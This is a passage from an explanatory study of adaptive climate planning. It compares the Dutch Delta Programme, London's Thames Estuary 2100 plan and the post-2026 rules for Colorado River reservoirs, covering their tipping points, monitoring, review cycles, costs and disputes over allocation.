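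Some signposts concern what people want. Hermans, Haasnoot and colleagues (2017), in *Designing monitoring arrangements for collaborative learning about adaptation pathways*, studied monitoring in the Delta Programme and concluded that planners need to separate technical signposts from political ones, because different people have to learn from them in different ways. Tide gauge readings, for example, are technical signposts. A political one is whether the country still wants an open shipping route to Rotterdam, which engineers can't settle by measuring more carefully.

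A list of signposts can also distract planners from what isn't on it. Hermans and colleagues describe a water company that required central approval for replacement parts above a certain price. Its engineers ordered the parts in smaller pieces to avoid the paperwork. Repairs went faster and the supply became more reliable, but the total cost went up, and a manager who checked only the large orders would have missed the increase. Frequent changes to the list don't solve this, because the people who collect the data grow tired and cynical, but a list left alone for decades can become a routine from which nobody learns. Hermans and colleagues advise planners to begin with the assumptions that matter most to the current policy and are least certain to hold, and to ask the other parties for their assumptions too.

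### A law, a fund and a standard

The Delta Programme began in 2010. The Water Act sets its annual schedule and provides for a delta commissioner, who draws up a yearly proposal on flood protection, fresh water and land use. The minister sends the proposal to parliament on Budget Day, together with the cabinet's response to the commissioner's recommendations (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, *Aanbieding Deltaprogramma 2026 en conceptkabinetsreactie DP2026 aan RFL*, 2025). Any disagreement the cabinet has with the commissioner is therefore public.

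The programme also has its own fund, the Delta Fund, which pays for work such as strengthening dikes and maintaining barriers. The fund spent about €1.94 billion in 2025, according to the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Jaarverslag van het Deltafonds (J)* (2026). That is less than a fifth of the country's spending on flood defences, fresh water and climate adaptation, which DutchNews (2026) puts at just over €11 billion a year, or about 1% of GDP.

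For flood protection, the programme has a standard and a deadline. The Deltaprogramma (2026), the edition for 2027, restates the aim that by 2050 everyone behind the dikes should have basic protection, meaning that a person's chance of dying in a flood is no more than 1 in 100,000 a year. Dutch law requires all the main flood defences to meet their standards by the same date. Because the standard is a number, engineers can calculate the sea level or river flow at which a particular dike stops meeting it.

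The law doesn't guarantee the money. Omroep Archipel's *Provincie vraagt Rijk om oplossing voor tekort van 12 miljard euro* reports that, by the province of Zuid-Holland's figures, the Delta Fund needs about €40 billion up to 2050 and has €28 billion available. The Dutch have about 1,400 km of dikes to strengthen in that time. The province gave these figures while asking for more national funding, so it had reason to stress the gap. But dike projects have become more expensive and taken longer since the current strengthening programme started in 2014, and the government plans to decide in 2030 whether it needs extra money to meet the legal deadline.

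### Six years of sea-level research

In 2019 the minister and the delta commissioner commissioned a research programme on sea-level rise. The minister, Vincent Karremans, sent parliament the results on 19 June 2026 in a letter, the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Afronding Kennisprogramma zeespiegelstijging* (2026). The researchers had tested the country's main water system against fixed rises of between 0.5 and 5 metres, whenever those might occur. They found different limits for different parts of the system:

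| Sea-level rise | What changes |
|---|---|
| 0.4 m | Surplus water at IJmuiden, on the North Sea Canal, no longer drains to the sea without pumps |
| 0.6 m | The storm surge barriers have to close more often |
| 0.8–1.0 m | The Afsluitdijk, the dam between the IJsselmeer and the sea, also depends on pumps |
| 1 m | 60% of the main flood defences, more than 2,100 km, have to be higher and wider than in 2050 |
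| 3 m or more | The present approach to flood protection may reach its technical limit |

The researchers chose fixed rises because they expected the climate scenarios to keep changing. By the time they finished, climate scientists were revising the emission scenarios again. Karremans told parliament that the findings still stood and that only the estimated dates would change, possibly to later ones. After the 2006 scenarios, by contrast, officials had to rewrite regulations and plans. Saving that paperwork is the clearest practical difference the method has made in the Netherlands, but it doesn't show that the method changed how any dike was built.

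The research also helped the ministry decide what could wait. The largest open choice is whether to keep the storm surge barriers, such as the Maeslant barrier, whose gates stay open for ships bound for Rotterdam and close when a storm threatens. The Dutch could one day replace such barriers with permanent dams or try other approaches. The researchers explored several for the period after 2100, including building out into the sea and adapting land use to the water. Karremans wrote that rising seas would not force that decision this century. The Maeslant and Eastern Scheldt barriers will be worn out and need replacing between 2070 and 2100, when he expects the sea to have risen about 70 cm.

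In the meantime, the ministry is trying to keep its options open. In December 2024, public authorities agreed to update the strips of land they reserve for future dikes. The ministry also wants to protect sand stocks in the North Sea. Engineers maintain the coast by spreading sand along it, and could continue to do so up to a sea-level rise of 5 metres, but they would need much more sand, and other users are competing for the same seabed. The pathways gave officials more reason to protect sand that may not be needed for decades.

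The method has had less effect on construction so far. In three dike projects, engineers have tried out designs that later generations can extend, and the ministry is still considering how to make this normal practice. The ministry is also continuing research at KNMI into the Antarctic ice sheet and Atlantic currents, which may give earlier warning of a change in the pace of sea level rise than tide gauges can.

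### The 2026 reassessment

The planners promised that the programme's partners would review its main decisions and regional strategies every six years, and the first two reviews took place on schedule. The results of the first went into the edition for 2021, as the Deltaprogramma (2025) records. The second began in mid-2023, according to *Delta Program Review Highlights the Need for Additional Measures and Decisions*, an account by the regional water board HHNK. The delta commissioner, Co Verdaas, gave the second review's results to Karremans on 7 September 2026, and they became the basis for the edition published on Budget Day eight days later.

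The second review changed the advice. The Deltaprogramma's *Het leven in de Nederlandse delta gaat ingrijpend veranderen* (2026) concludes that the Netherlands cannot continue on its present course, because the climate is changing faster than planners had foreseen. Verdaas wants the country to begin preparing now for the Maeslant barrier's successor, reserve land along the rivers soon so that they can be widened at bottlenecks, and increase the freshwater supply from the IJsselmeer by changing the lake's level in steps. The country also needs large new pumps at IJmuiden and, later, on the Afsluitdijk.

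The pumps follow the order of the tipping points, first 0.4 metres and then 0.8 to 1.0 metres. IamExpat's *22bn euros is bare minimum for Dutch flood safety, report warns* gives a cost of €1.4–2.3 billion for IJmuiden alone. According to DutchNews, Verdaas thinks total water spending has to at least double, to 2% of GDP, and that even this won't prevent all the damage.

Verdaas's call to start on the barrier is mostly compatible with the minister's letter of three months earlier, because preparing for a choice is different from making it. The year 2070 was 44 years away. If planning and building a successor took 40 years, the decision would be due in 2030, and if they took 20, it could wait until 2050. Verdaas was considering the river as well as the sea, because an open river mouth lets salt water in when the river is low and can become dangerous when the river is high. The two men did give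 different reasons for the timing, with the minister citing the age of the barriers and Verdaas the speed of climate change.

This review took place because it was due, six years after the last one. It also came at the end of a summer when the country had a water shortage for seven weeks in a row, which Verdaas cited in arguing for change. Extreme events like that drought make poor signposts but get politicians' attention. His recommendations are only advice. The cabinet and parliament control the money, and they have yet to choose between an open and a closed river mouth.

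The approach is spreading beyond water. In May 2026 the government published a draft climate adaptation strategy that also covers housing, farming and nature. Rijksoverheid's *Volgende stap om Nederland weerbaar te houden bij klimaatverandering* (2026) explains that the speed of climate change will determine which choices arise and when.

### Thresholds that planners left open

The programme aims to make the Netherlands resilient to freshwater shortages by 2050. The goal doesn't specify how dry a year the country should be able to withstand, or how much water farmers, shippers and nature reserves should get in such a year. Engineers therefore can't calculate a tipping point for it as they can for a dike.

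One reason for planners to leave a threshold open is that some limits are gradual. Above a rise of 60 cm, the storm barriers will close more often, which holds up ships and harms the tidal nature of the Eastern Scheldt, but no particular number of closures counts as failure. The authorities could close the barriers less often by letting the water rise higher first, but people living outside the dikes near Rotterdam would then have more flooding. Any threshold in centimetres therefore depends on how much weight the port gets relative to those residents.

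People also disagree about such weights. In his letter, Karremans noted that the costs of every package of measures fall unevenly across regions and sectors, and that the right moment to choose depends on economic and social wishes as well as on water. Hermans and colleagues argue more broadly that the parties to a plan may never agree on one set of objectives, and that their values change over the decades. If today's parties set a firm threshold, they would have to settle who loses, perhaps 50 years before anyone needs to know. If they leave the threshold open, they can still agree to reserve land and build pumps.

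This vagueness has probably done little harm in flood protection, because the legal standard applies whichever kind of barrier the Dutch choose. It looks more like a weakness in freshwater supply, which has no comparable standard. The Dutch court of audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) reported in *Zorgen over zoetwater* (2026) that nearly three quarters of the freshwater measures in the first phase, from 2015 to 2021, ran late. Fifteen measures in the main rivers and lakes were three years behind on average. The national fund and the regions spent €513 million on the first phase, 40% more than the €365 million budgeted.

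The auditors found these delays worrying because the minister had regarded the measures as the easy ones. Many were already in other plans before the programme included them, so they aren't decisions that the method produced. One, a new rule for managing the level of the IJsselmeer, took effect five years late, and Verdaas is now asking for further changes to the same lake. Another, equipment to measure the flow in the Neder-Rijn and Lek rivers continuously, came four years late. Planners need readings of that kind to use low river flow as a signpost.

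Delays like these also change the lead-time calculation. In the invented example, if the new dike takes three years longer than planned, the district has 27 years left to decide at the slow rate of rise and is already three years late at the fast rate.

The auditors recommended more concrete goals and more realistic schedules. They did not show that vague goals caused the delays, and they found that measures often kept to schedule when the minister shared the cost and involved regional authorities in time. The programme has also achieved something without a precise goal. For 2021–2027, public authorities set aside €800 million for freshwater measures such as water storage and winding streams, and the Deltaprogramma reports that the drought of 2026 would have caused considerably more trouble without them. But it can't report whether the country is on course for 2050, because it hasn't defined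 what that would mean. The edition for 2027 lists setting targets for water availability as a task to be done, eleven years after the first phase began.

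## The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

British planners took a similar approach to the Dutch in protecting London. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river in the east of the city, has kept storm surges out of the capital since the early 1980s. A surge can raise the water in the estuary by one to three metres, and one in 1953 killed people and did extensive damage further east. Engineers built the Barrier in response and designed it to last until 2030. In 2002 the Environment Agency, the public body that manages flood risk in England, began a six-year project, costing about £16 million, to plan what should come next. The resulting *TE2100 Plan* (2012) covers tidal flooding up to 2100.

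The Barrier is part of a system that also includes 330 km of walls and embankments and eight other major barriers and gates, according to the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*. Downstream of the Barrier, to the east, the walls have to hold back ordinary high tides and storm surges. Upstream, to the west, the walls are lower and hold back only ordinary tides, so operators close the Barrier when they forecast a tide that would come over them. As the sea rises, the downstream walls become too low for storm surges, and the upstream walls become too low for ordinary tides, so operators have to close the Barrier more often.

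### Starting from the defences

Like the Dutch, the planners began with adaptation tipping points. They looked for the limits of the existing defences, the engineering limit of the Barrier, and the level at which people would have to leave parts of London, and only then turned to climate projections.

The central projection was a rise of 90 cm by 2100. Experts first put the worst case at 4.2 metres by adding up the largest plausible contribution from every known source, without considering how the contributions were related. They lowered this to 2.7 metres after new modelling of storm surges and a closer look at sea levels in the distant past. The research also suggested that the Barrier would last longer than planners had first thought, according to the website Climate London.

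The planners grouped the possible measures into four packages, which between them covered the whole range up to 4.2 metres. The first package makes the most of the existing system:

| Rise in water level | Measure |
|---|---|
| 20–30 cm | Raise the smaller defences around the estuary |
| 60–70 cm | Rotate the Barrier's gates past their normal closed position, and restore high walls upstream |
| 80–90 cm | Improve the Barrier itself and raise the downstream walls |

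With all these improvements, the system could cope with a rise of about 2.3 metres. The other packages included storing floodwater on marshes, building a new barrier further downstream, and building a barrage (a permanent dam with locks for ships). The planners expected to need the barrage if the water rose by 4.2 metres.

The routes are the same until the water has risen by more than 50 cm, and even then planners could switch between them at low cost. They could therefore begin the early work without choosing a package. The early work stayed the same when the experts lowered the worst-case estimate by 1.5 metres.

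The planners also compared costs and benefits, and on the central projection a new barrier at Long Reach, near Dartford, came slightly ahead of improving the existing one. The worst case changed the ranking of the long-term options but not the choice of what to do first. Doing the minimum would bring £88 of benefits for every £1 spent, the highest ratio of any option, and there was a strong case for spending more. London was an easy place to try the method because the property at risk is so valuable that almost any reasonable protection pays for itself. It also helped that one variable, the water level, dominated the analysis, and that the existing defences were good enough to give the planners time.

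They expected the Barrier to provide the required protection until about 2070. Upgrading or replacing it would cost between £1.6 billion and £5.3 billion, and they thought they could leave the decision until 2050.

### Ten indicators and two reviews

The Environment Agency monitors ten indicators to check whether those dates still hold. Three cover sea level, extreme water levels and river flows, and two cover the condition of the walls and the operation of the Barrier. The other five cover people and property, erosion, wildlife habitat, the social and commercial value of the riverside, and attitudes to flooding. Under the schedule in its *Taking an adaptive approach*, the Agency checks the indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten.

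The first review, in 2016, recommended no changes. Its non-technical summary, the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), reports that the sea had risen by about 4.5 mm a year between 1999 and 2014, slightly faster than the plan had projected, and that peak surges and river flows showed no trend. But the reviewers had no data on waves, couldn't accurately measure the habitat between high and low tide, and had no results for land-use planning. They relied on a national survey for attitudes to flooding, which they admitted might not represent people on the Thames. That recommendation therefore rested on fewer than ten working indicators, though most of the gaps didn't affect the timing of flood defences.

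The ten-year monitoring review, published on the same day under the same main title (Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021)), had better data. Sea level at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, rose by 3.6 mm a year between 1990 and 2018, compared with 1.4 mm a year since 1911. The recent rate was similar to the plan's projection. There was no statistically significant increase in annual closures of the Barrier, even though operators closed it 50 times in the winter of 2013–14, when river flows were exceptionally high.

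Inspectors found that 97.5% of the walls met their required condition, down from 98.6% five years earlier and just below the Agency's target of 98%. The reviewers thought the defences might be deteriorating faster than the maintenance programme allowed for, because of their age and the changing climate.

None of the water measurements required a change of plan, but the projections and the official guidance had changed. In its new guidance, the Agency told planners to concentrate on the highest scenario in the 2018 national climate projections, a rise of 1.15 metres at Southend between 1990 and 2100. Analysts had also raised their estimate of the present-day level of the highest regular tides and lowered their estimate for storm tides. These revisions alone suggested raising the upstream walls sooner and the downstream walls possibly later. Like their Dutch counterparts, the planners still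 needed forecasts to decide when to act.

### The deadlines move

The Agency published its revised plan in spring 2023. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* explains most of the changes to the timetable:

| | 2012 plan | 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| First raising of downstream walls | 2040 | 2040 |
| Time needed to plan that work | 5 years | 10–15 years |
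| First raising of upstream walls | 2065 | 2050 |
| Decision on the Barrier's future | 2050 | 2040 |
| New or upgraded barrier in operation | 2070 | 2070 |
| Second raising of upstream walls | 2100 | 2090 |

The upstream deadline depends on how often the Barrier can close. The Agency's limit is an average of 50 closures a year, or about one high tide in 14. Beyond that, engineers would have too little time for maintenance, and the gates might fail when London needed them. Higher walls upstream let operators leave the gates open for higher tides, so the Barrier closes less often.

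The 2012 plan had used the projected height of the highest regular tides to estimate when closures would reach the limit. For the revision, the planners also had a tool that simulates a range of possible futures and allows for tidal cycles, surges, river flows and better forecasting. Brand and Haigh describe how the tool informed the plan's critical deadlines. Forecasting matters because operators sometimes close the gates as a precaution when they aren't sure how high a tide will be. The plan assumes that by 2040 they will be able to predict every high tide to within 20 cm. If they can't, the upstream walls may have to go up even sooner.

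The Agency moved the decision on the Barrier earlier for a different reason. The 2070 deadline stayed the same, but the Agency concluded that planning and approval would take longer than it had allowed, so it increased the time between the decision and a working barrier from 20 years to 30.

The planners had underestimated the planning time for the downstream work by even more. They had allowed five years, but it needs 10 to 15. To meet the 2040 deadline, planning therefore has to start between 2025 and 2030, rather than in 2035. When the Agency revised the plan in 2023, that start was two to seven years away, instead of twelve. None of the ten indicators measures how long planning takes, so even perfect monitoring of the sea would not have revealed the mistake. The Agency found it by reviewing the whole plan and consulting its partners, rather than only checking the tide gauges.

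### What the planners kept

The wall heights stayed fixed. If the projections change again, planners will move the date by which each wall has to reach its next height, but not the height itself. A landowner can therefore design a wall now and know how high it has to be.

The plan also has a flood risk policy for each of 23 areas. In most areas downstream of the Barrier, the policy sets a standard by requiring the authorities to keep up with climate change so that the risk doesn't increase. In most areas upstream, it sets a direction by requiring further action to reduce the risk. In a third group, mostly marshes with few buildings, the authorities maintain the defences at their present level and accept that floods will become more common. These policies show which marsh walls to leave as they are, unlike a general goal to protect the estuary.

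Parts of west London are also in the third group, and people there could lose some of their current protection from river flooding. Operators now close the Barrier during some river floods, because keeping the tide out leaves more room for water coming down the Thames. Engineers did not design the Barrier for this, and the Environment Agency warns on its *West London Communities Information Page* that if the extra closures continue, the Barrier won't be reliable enough for its original purpose. The plan proposes to phase them out by 2035, which could leave some Londoners at greater risk from the river even if the plan still protects the city from the sea. Staff are still investigating other ways to protect these neighbourhoods, and the Agency's *West London Communities project* scheduled talks with residents for 2026.

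The planners changed the aims more freely. The original plan focused on the benefits of managing tidal floods. The 2023 version also seeks to restore ecosystems, cut carbon emissions and improve the riverside for the public. The plan now has three formal aims instead of five, but planners have more purposes to balance when they design a wall. A wider embankment with a path and a strip of saltmarsh may serve several purposes, but it needs more land and may cost more. The broader aims make the plan less precise about priorities, though they don't change how high the defences must be.

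The Agency also corrected one of its environmental targets. It had expected rising water to destroy 1,200 hectares of intertidal habitat by 2105, and now expects a loss of 598 hectares. The old figure included an allowance for uncertainty, and the planners kept it in 2016 because they lacked the measurements to replace it.

So far, the Agency has kept to its cycle of reviews, with some delay. In 2021 it promised the updated plan for 2022, but published it in 2023. It planned the 15-year monitoring review for 2025, and on 6 August 2026 it added a non-technical summary to the plan's main web page, the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023).

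### The choice still to come

The largest decision in the plan is what to do about the Barrier, and nobody has made it. In 2012 the planners favoured two options, upgrading the Barrier where it stands or building a new one at Long Reach. When they repeated the economic analysis for the 2023 revision, the costs and benefits of the options had become much closer, so they reopened all of them. The Environment Agency now lists seven, of which four have very similar balances of costs and benefits:

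- upgrade the existing Barrier
- store floodwater on four marshes and upgrade the Barrier later
- build a new barrier with one set of gates at Long Reach
- build the same kind of barrier at Gravesend Reach, further downstream

Planners had dropped the flood storage option during the original project after more detailed modelling. The option still depends on more reliable flood forecasts than the Agency has now.

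The other three options add a second set of gates and locks, so that operators could shut out many ordinary high tides while still letting ships through. They cost too much to justify on current projections, but the Agency expects London to need such a barrier by 2120, whichever option it chooses first. Raising the upstream walls again would by then change the riverside too much. Much later, engineers may have to turn the barrier into a permanently closed barrage. The choice due by 2040, which the Agency calls the "end-of-century option", is therefore one stage in a longer sequence.

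Whether it makes sense to wait depends on why the four options are close. If some would do much better with a fast rise in sea level and others with a slow one, planners can gain a lot by learning more before they choose. If all four would do about equally well in every likely future, waiting gains little, and the authorities might as well choose now and give landowners some certainty. The Agency's published comparison gives only the overall balance, which fits either explanation.

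To keep its options open, the Agency needs rights to land for every one of them, in an estuary where demand for land is very high. In December 2025 it published maps of two areas where a new barrier might go, covering 4 km² at Long Reach and 7 km² at Gravesend Reach. The barrier would occupy only part of one of them. The Agency wants the land ready by 2050, so it has to start narrowing down these areas well before construction.

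The 2070 deadline could also be too late. e-mc2.gr's *Before the flood*, a republished article, quotes Ivan Haigh, who worked on the closure tool, as fairly confident that the Barrier can last until 2050 or 2060. That estimate assumes that the Agency stops closing it for river floods, improves its forecasts and raises the walls. This is one expert's opinion, reported second-hand, and he didn't predict that the Barrier would fail soon afterwards. But if London needed a successor by 2060, a 30-year lead time would make the decision due in 2030. The Agency has promised to reassess all the options by that year, so it could notice the problem in time, but with little margin.

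### Other people's walls

The Agency can set a deadline for work on a wall, but somebody else usually has to meet it. According to its 2021 monitoring review, the Agency maintains only 12% of the roughly 3,000 walls and embankments, though its sections are longer than average and make up 39% of the total length. Other organisations and private landowners maintain the rest, including most of the defences upstream of the Barrier.

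In most of London, a law from 1879 allows the Agency to bring a neglected wall up to the specified level and condition and charge the owner. Further out, the Agency has no express power to force owners to do maintenance, although it can ask them to contribute to the cost.

This arrangement has worked reasonably well for upkeep, given that 97.5% of the defences were in the required condition. Raising walls will be harder. Some upstream walls have to be about 50 cm higher by 2050, but each owner may want to wait until it redevelops the site behind the wall. A riverside is only fully protected once every section is high enough, so one slow owner can delay full protection for the neighbours.

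The original plan gave precise heights and dates, but partners told the Agency that it didn't make clear enough who was responsible for what. The 2023 version names who has to achieve each outcome and sets a 2030 deadline for strategies that combine higher walls with other changes to the riverside. The Agency wants councils to include those strategies in their statutory local plans.

*Thames Estuary Asset Management 2100 programme (TEAM2100)*, a project page from the Institution of Civil Engineers, records that a programme of inspection and repair began in 2015. Engineers finished refurbishing the Queenborough Barrier in Kent in 2018, and in 2022 they installed new lock gates at the Port of Tilbury that also serve as a flood defence. These repairs are useful, but the authorities would have needed to maintain the system under almost any plan.

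### What a fixed plan would have done

An ordinary plan would have chosen one forecast and one design to suit it. If planners had committed to the first worst case of 4.2 metres, they would have been preparing for a barrage that they no longer expected to need this century once experts lowered the figure. Building early is expensive even when the design is right. At a discount rate of 3% a year, spending £3 billion in 30 years is equivalent to spending £1.24 billion today, so a government that built the new barrier 30 years too soon would lose more than half the money's value.

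A more likely fixed plan would have followed the central forecast of 90 cm and adopted the option that ranked highest in the original analysis, a new barrier at Long Reach by 2070. By 2026 such a plan would probably have produced much the same repairs and no new barrier. It might even have had an advantage, because the authorities could have concentrated on securing one site. The adaptive plan has therefore made little visible difference to the river so far.

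The existing Barrier came from a fixed plan. Its designers projected past rates of sea-level rise forward to 2030 and gave it a very high standard of protection. That protection allowed their successors to wait before committing to major works. A city with weak defences would have had to commit much sooner, even under an adaptive plan.

The scheduled review has produced the clearest benefit on the Thames. Under the original assumptions, planners would have expected to start preparing the downstream walls in 2035, and only then discovered that they were five to ten years late. Someone might have caught the error without a scheduled review, since public authorities do revise fixed plans, as Dutch officials did when new climate scenarios came out in 2006. But officials would not have learned from new climate scenarios how long it takes to get a wall approved. If nobody had corrected the upstream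 deadline either, the first raising of the upstream walls could have finished 15 years too late, and the Barrier would have had to close more than 50 times in an average year until the work was done.

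## The Colorado River and the Louisiana coast

London's planners could postpone their largest decision because the city's defences were already good. Planners on the Colorado River and the Louisiana coast had less time, because the Colorado's reservoirs were emptying and Louisiana's marshes were turning into open water. Both groups used RDM with RAND's help, and both needed concessions from people who could refuse.

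### More rights than water

The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people in seven American states, along with 30 tribes and part of Mexico. In a 1922 compact, the states divided the river between the Upper Basin (Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming) and the Lower Basin (Arizona, California and Nevada), allotting each 7.5 million acre-feet a year. An acre-foot covers an acre to a depth of one foot and supplies up to three households for a year.

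The negotiators relied on measurements from wet years. The river carried about 18 million acre-feet a year between 1906 and 1921, according to *Reclamation Publishes Final Environmental Impact Statement for Future Colorado River Operations*, by the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the main dams. It averaged 11.8 million from 2012 to 2021, the driest ten years on record.

*The Arizona-Nevada-California water war is heating up* (2026), a Los Angeles Times column, explains that the compact also guarantees the Lower Basin 75 million acre-feet over any ten years. In a decade like 2012–2021, that guarantee would leave the Upper Basin with 43 million, or 4.3 million a year instead of 7.5 million, before subtracting evaporation or Mexico's share. The Upper Basin states can therefore argue that the drought has already cut their supply, while the Lower Basin states can respond that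 they are only asking for what the compact promises.

Two large reservoirs, Lake Powell and, further downstream, Lake Mead, store water from wet years for dry ones. In most years since 2000, people have used more water than flowed in. By mid-October 2026, Lake Mead was 27% full and Lake Powell 22%, according to Duhownik's *Arizona joins lawsuit challenging Colorado River cuts*.

### The 2012 study

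In January 2010 the Bureau and the seven states began a study of the river's next 50 years. RAND joined two years later to identify the conditions that would cause the system to fail and the measures that would help, according to a summary reposted in Coyote Gulch's *Adapting to a Changing #ColoradoRiver* (2013).

The team simulated 23,508 futures. Each combined one of 1,959 sequences of river flow with one of six projections of demand and one of two assumptions about how the reservoirs would operate after 2026. The flow sequences came from river gauges, climate models or tree rings, which preserve traces of droughts from long before anyone measured the river.

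Using scenario discovery, the analysts found that each of the two main failures usually required a pair of conditions to occur together (flows in millions of acre-feet a year):

| Failure | Long-term average flow | Average in the driest eight years |
|---|---|---|
| Lake Mead falls below 1,000 feet above sea level | below 15 | below 13 |
| The Upper Basin can't deliver the ten-year amount | below 13.8 | below 11.2 |

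The first pair did not require a drastic change in the climate. The long-term average in the gauge record was already about 15 million, so a bad enough drought could bring Lake Mead down. Such a drought was beginning as the team finished its work. The decade from 2012 to 2021 was longer and drier than the eight-year drought in the first row.

The team also tested packages of measures that managers would use only when conditions on the river required them. In nearly every future, the simulated managers had to save water in cities and on farms. They turned to more expensive measures, such as large desalination plants, mainly in the drier futures. The states could therefore have agreed to begin with conservation without agreeing on a forecast, as Kalra hoped in the World Bank paper. Even the largest packages did not prevent every failure.

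Nobody had to act on these findings. In *Colorado River Basin Water Supply and Demand Study*, a presentation to a Colorado water district, Jerla (2013) described the work as a planning study that would provide a technical foundation but not result in any decisions. In 2019 the states adopted drought contingency plans, and Congress passed a law to put them into effect. But the reservoirs were low by then, so the states might well have adopted the plans without the study.

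### Rules for the river after 2026

The analysts' next attempt was tied to a decision this time. The current rules for Lake Powell and Lake Mead date from 2007 and expire at the end of 2026, as do the drought plans. Under the 2007 rules, the federal government cuts deliveries to the Lower Basin when Lake Mead falls to certain levels. Adaptive planners recommend triggers like these, but the cuts were too small. In *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), its draft environmental impact statement on the rules that will follow, the Bureau of Reclamation concluded that the reservoirs had stayed low despite almost continuous emergency measures.

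Federal law requires a statement of this kind before a major decision. The Bureau of Reclamation based its analysis on methods for deep uncertainty, and explains how in an appendix, *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026). Hydrologists expect a drier river but don't agree on how much drier or how soon, so the Bureau declined to assign odds to possible futures. It combined 400 sequences of river flow with three starting levels for the reservoirs, and ran each option in the resulting 1,200 futures from 2027 to 2060.

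Next they set pass marks. One was that Lake Powell should stay above 3,500 feet in every month, ten feet above the level at which the dam can no longer generate power and has trouble releasing enough water downstream. An option's robustness was the percentage of futures in which it passed. The Bureau worked with specialists to set similar marks for 17 subjects, including fish, dust and electricity, and ran more than 100 analyses.

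The analysts then used scenario discovery again, with an algorithm to find which measure of flow, such as the driest single year or the driest decade, best predicted failure. One option, Supply Driven, was likely to let Lake Powell fall below 3,500 feet if the river's flow averaged less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year over a decade. Since the decade to 2021 averaged 11.8 million, negotiators could see that this option would probably fail unless the future was wetter than the recent past.

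The robustness percentages are harder to interpret, because they depend on how many wet and dry sequences the analysts included. Mogensen and Thorstad's objection to counting futures applies here. The Bureau advises readers to use the percentages only to rank the options, but a different mix of sequences could also change the ranking if one option copes better with moderate droughts and another with severe ones. The flow thresholds depend less on the mix, but they still depend on it, because the Bureau chose each one so that about 90% of the futures predicted to pass actually did.

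Another problem with the pass mark for Lake Powell is that a single month at 3,499 feet counts as much of a failure as twenty years without hydropower. Helgeson raised the same problem about the Boston reservoirs.

In November 2023 the Bureau put a version of its model on a public website, where anyone could design a way of running the reservoirs and test it. Two years later, 791 people had registered and created 356 strategies. The site helped shape two of the options in the draft statement, the clearest evidence that the method changed what the government considered. In comments published by Audubon (2026), a coalition of conservation groups welcomed the approach because the analysis did not assume the river would soon recover.

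### Five options and the missing one

The draft statement compared five options. In this table, the amounts are in millions of acre-feet a year, and the cuts include an assumed share for Mexico:

| Option | Largest cut to the Lower Basin | What determines the cut | Water the Upper Basin would save |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Action | 0.6 | Level of Lake Mead | None specified |
| Basic Coordination | 1.48 | Level of Lake Mead | None specified |
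| Enhanced Coordination | 3.0 | Combined storage in both reservoirs | Up to 0.2, rising to 0.35 |
| Maximum Operational Flexibility | 4.0 | Storage in seven reservoirs, and recent flows | 0.2 on average |
| Supply Driven | 2.1 | Level of Lake Mead | Up to 0.2 |

Under Enhanced Coordination, for example, cuts begin at 1.3 million acre-feet when the two reservoirs are 60% full and rise in a straight line to 3.0 million when they are 30% full. In October 2026 both reservoirs were below 30%, so under this rule the Lower Basin would have started with the maximum cut.

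The options also differ in how the Lower Basin would divide its cuts. If cuts follow priority, users with the most recent rights lose their water first. Arizona fares badly under this rule because the canal that supplies Phoenix and Tucson has a low priority. *Pro rata* cuts would instead take the same percentage from everyone.

Across the five options, the largest cut to the Lower Basin ranged from 0.6 to 4.0 million acre-feet, while the Upper Basin never had to save more than 0.35 million. No option included a large cut upstream, because the Bureau regarded particular conservation projects in the Upper Basin as outside the scope of the statement and not necessarily a federal matter. But however many futures the Bureau simulated, it could not learn how a more equal division would perform without modeling one.

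The Bureau named no preferred option in the draft because it still hoped the states would agree. It warned that in critically dry futures, even unprecedented cuts might not stabilise the reservoirs.

### A framework in place of an agreement

The states missed a federal deadline in February 2026, as KANW's *Feds to impose new cuts on lower Colorado River states* (2026) reports. The Department of the Interior, which includes the Bureau of Reclamation, had wanted rules that would last about 20 years. The Bureau's *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations Final EIS* (2026) cites the lack of consensus as the reason for abandoning long-term rules.

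On 21 August 2026, Interior instead adopted a ten-year framework that sets outer limits. The government will issue detailed rules within those limits every two years until 2036. It can release between 5 and 12 million acre-feet a year from Lake Powell and cut the Lower Basin's supply by up to 3 million acre-feet, or 40%. The Upper Basin has only a voluntary target of up to 200,000 acre-feet. If the states reach an agreement, the government can incorporate it.

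The plan is adaptive in form, with limits, a schedule and room for revision. The two-year cycle lets managers respond to current reservoir conditions. It also means that farmers and cities can't know how much water to expect in 2030, although one of the Bureau's stated aims was to make supplies more predictable.

The first set of rules, for 2027 and 2028, cuts the Lower Basin's use by 1.25 million acre-feet a year. National Law Review's *Interior’s Post-2026 Colorado River Operating Framework Draws Immediate Legal Challenge* gives the new allocations, and the last column shows what each state would have lost in a pro rata cut of the same size:

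| State | New allocation (acre-feet a year) | Cut | Pro rata cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 2,040,000 | 760,000 (27.1%) | 467,000 |
| California | 3,960,000 | 440,000 (10%) | 733,000 |
| Nevada | 250,000 | 50,000 (16.7%) | 50,000 |

Nevada loses exactly its pro rata share. Arizona loses about 293,000 acre-feet more than its share, and California loses that much less than its share. The three states must also save and store at least another 700,000 acre-feet.

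### Who takes the loss?

Nevada sued three days after Interior's decision, alleging that the government misapplied the law of the river, considered too narrow a range of options and failed to assess the effects properly. Arizona asked to join the case in October. Nevada wants the court to strike down both the ten-year framework and the two-year rules, but Arizona wants to keep the two-year rules because they give it some predictability (KSUT, *Arizona joins Nevada in Colorado River lawsuit*, 2026). In early November the federal government asked for more time to respond (Klepp, *Federal government seeks more time to respond to Arizona's Colorado River lawsuit*, 2026).

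Only the Lower Basin states had offered new cuts during the negotiations. *Arizona water agencies are in court over the Colorado River* (2026), from the Phoenix public radio station KJZZ, reports that the Upper Basin states say they are already cutting back, because less snow melts into their rivers than before and they still have to send a fixed amount downstream. Officials at Arizona's main canal say the Upper Basin states have already delivered less than the law requires.

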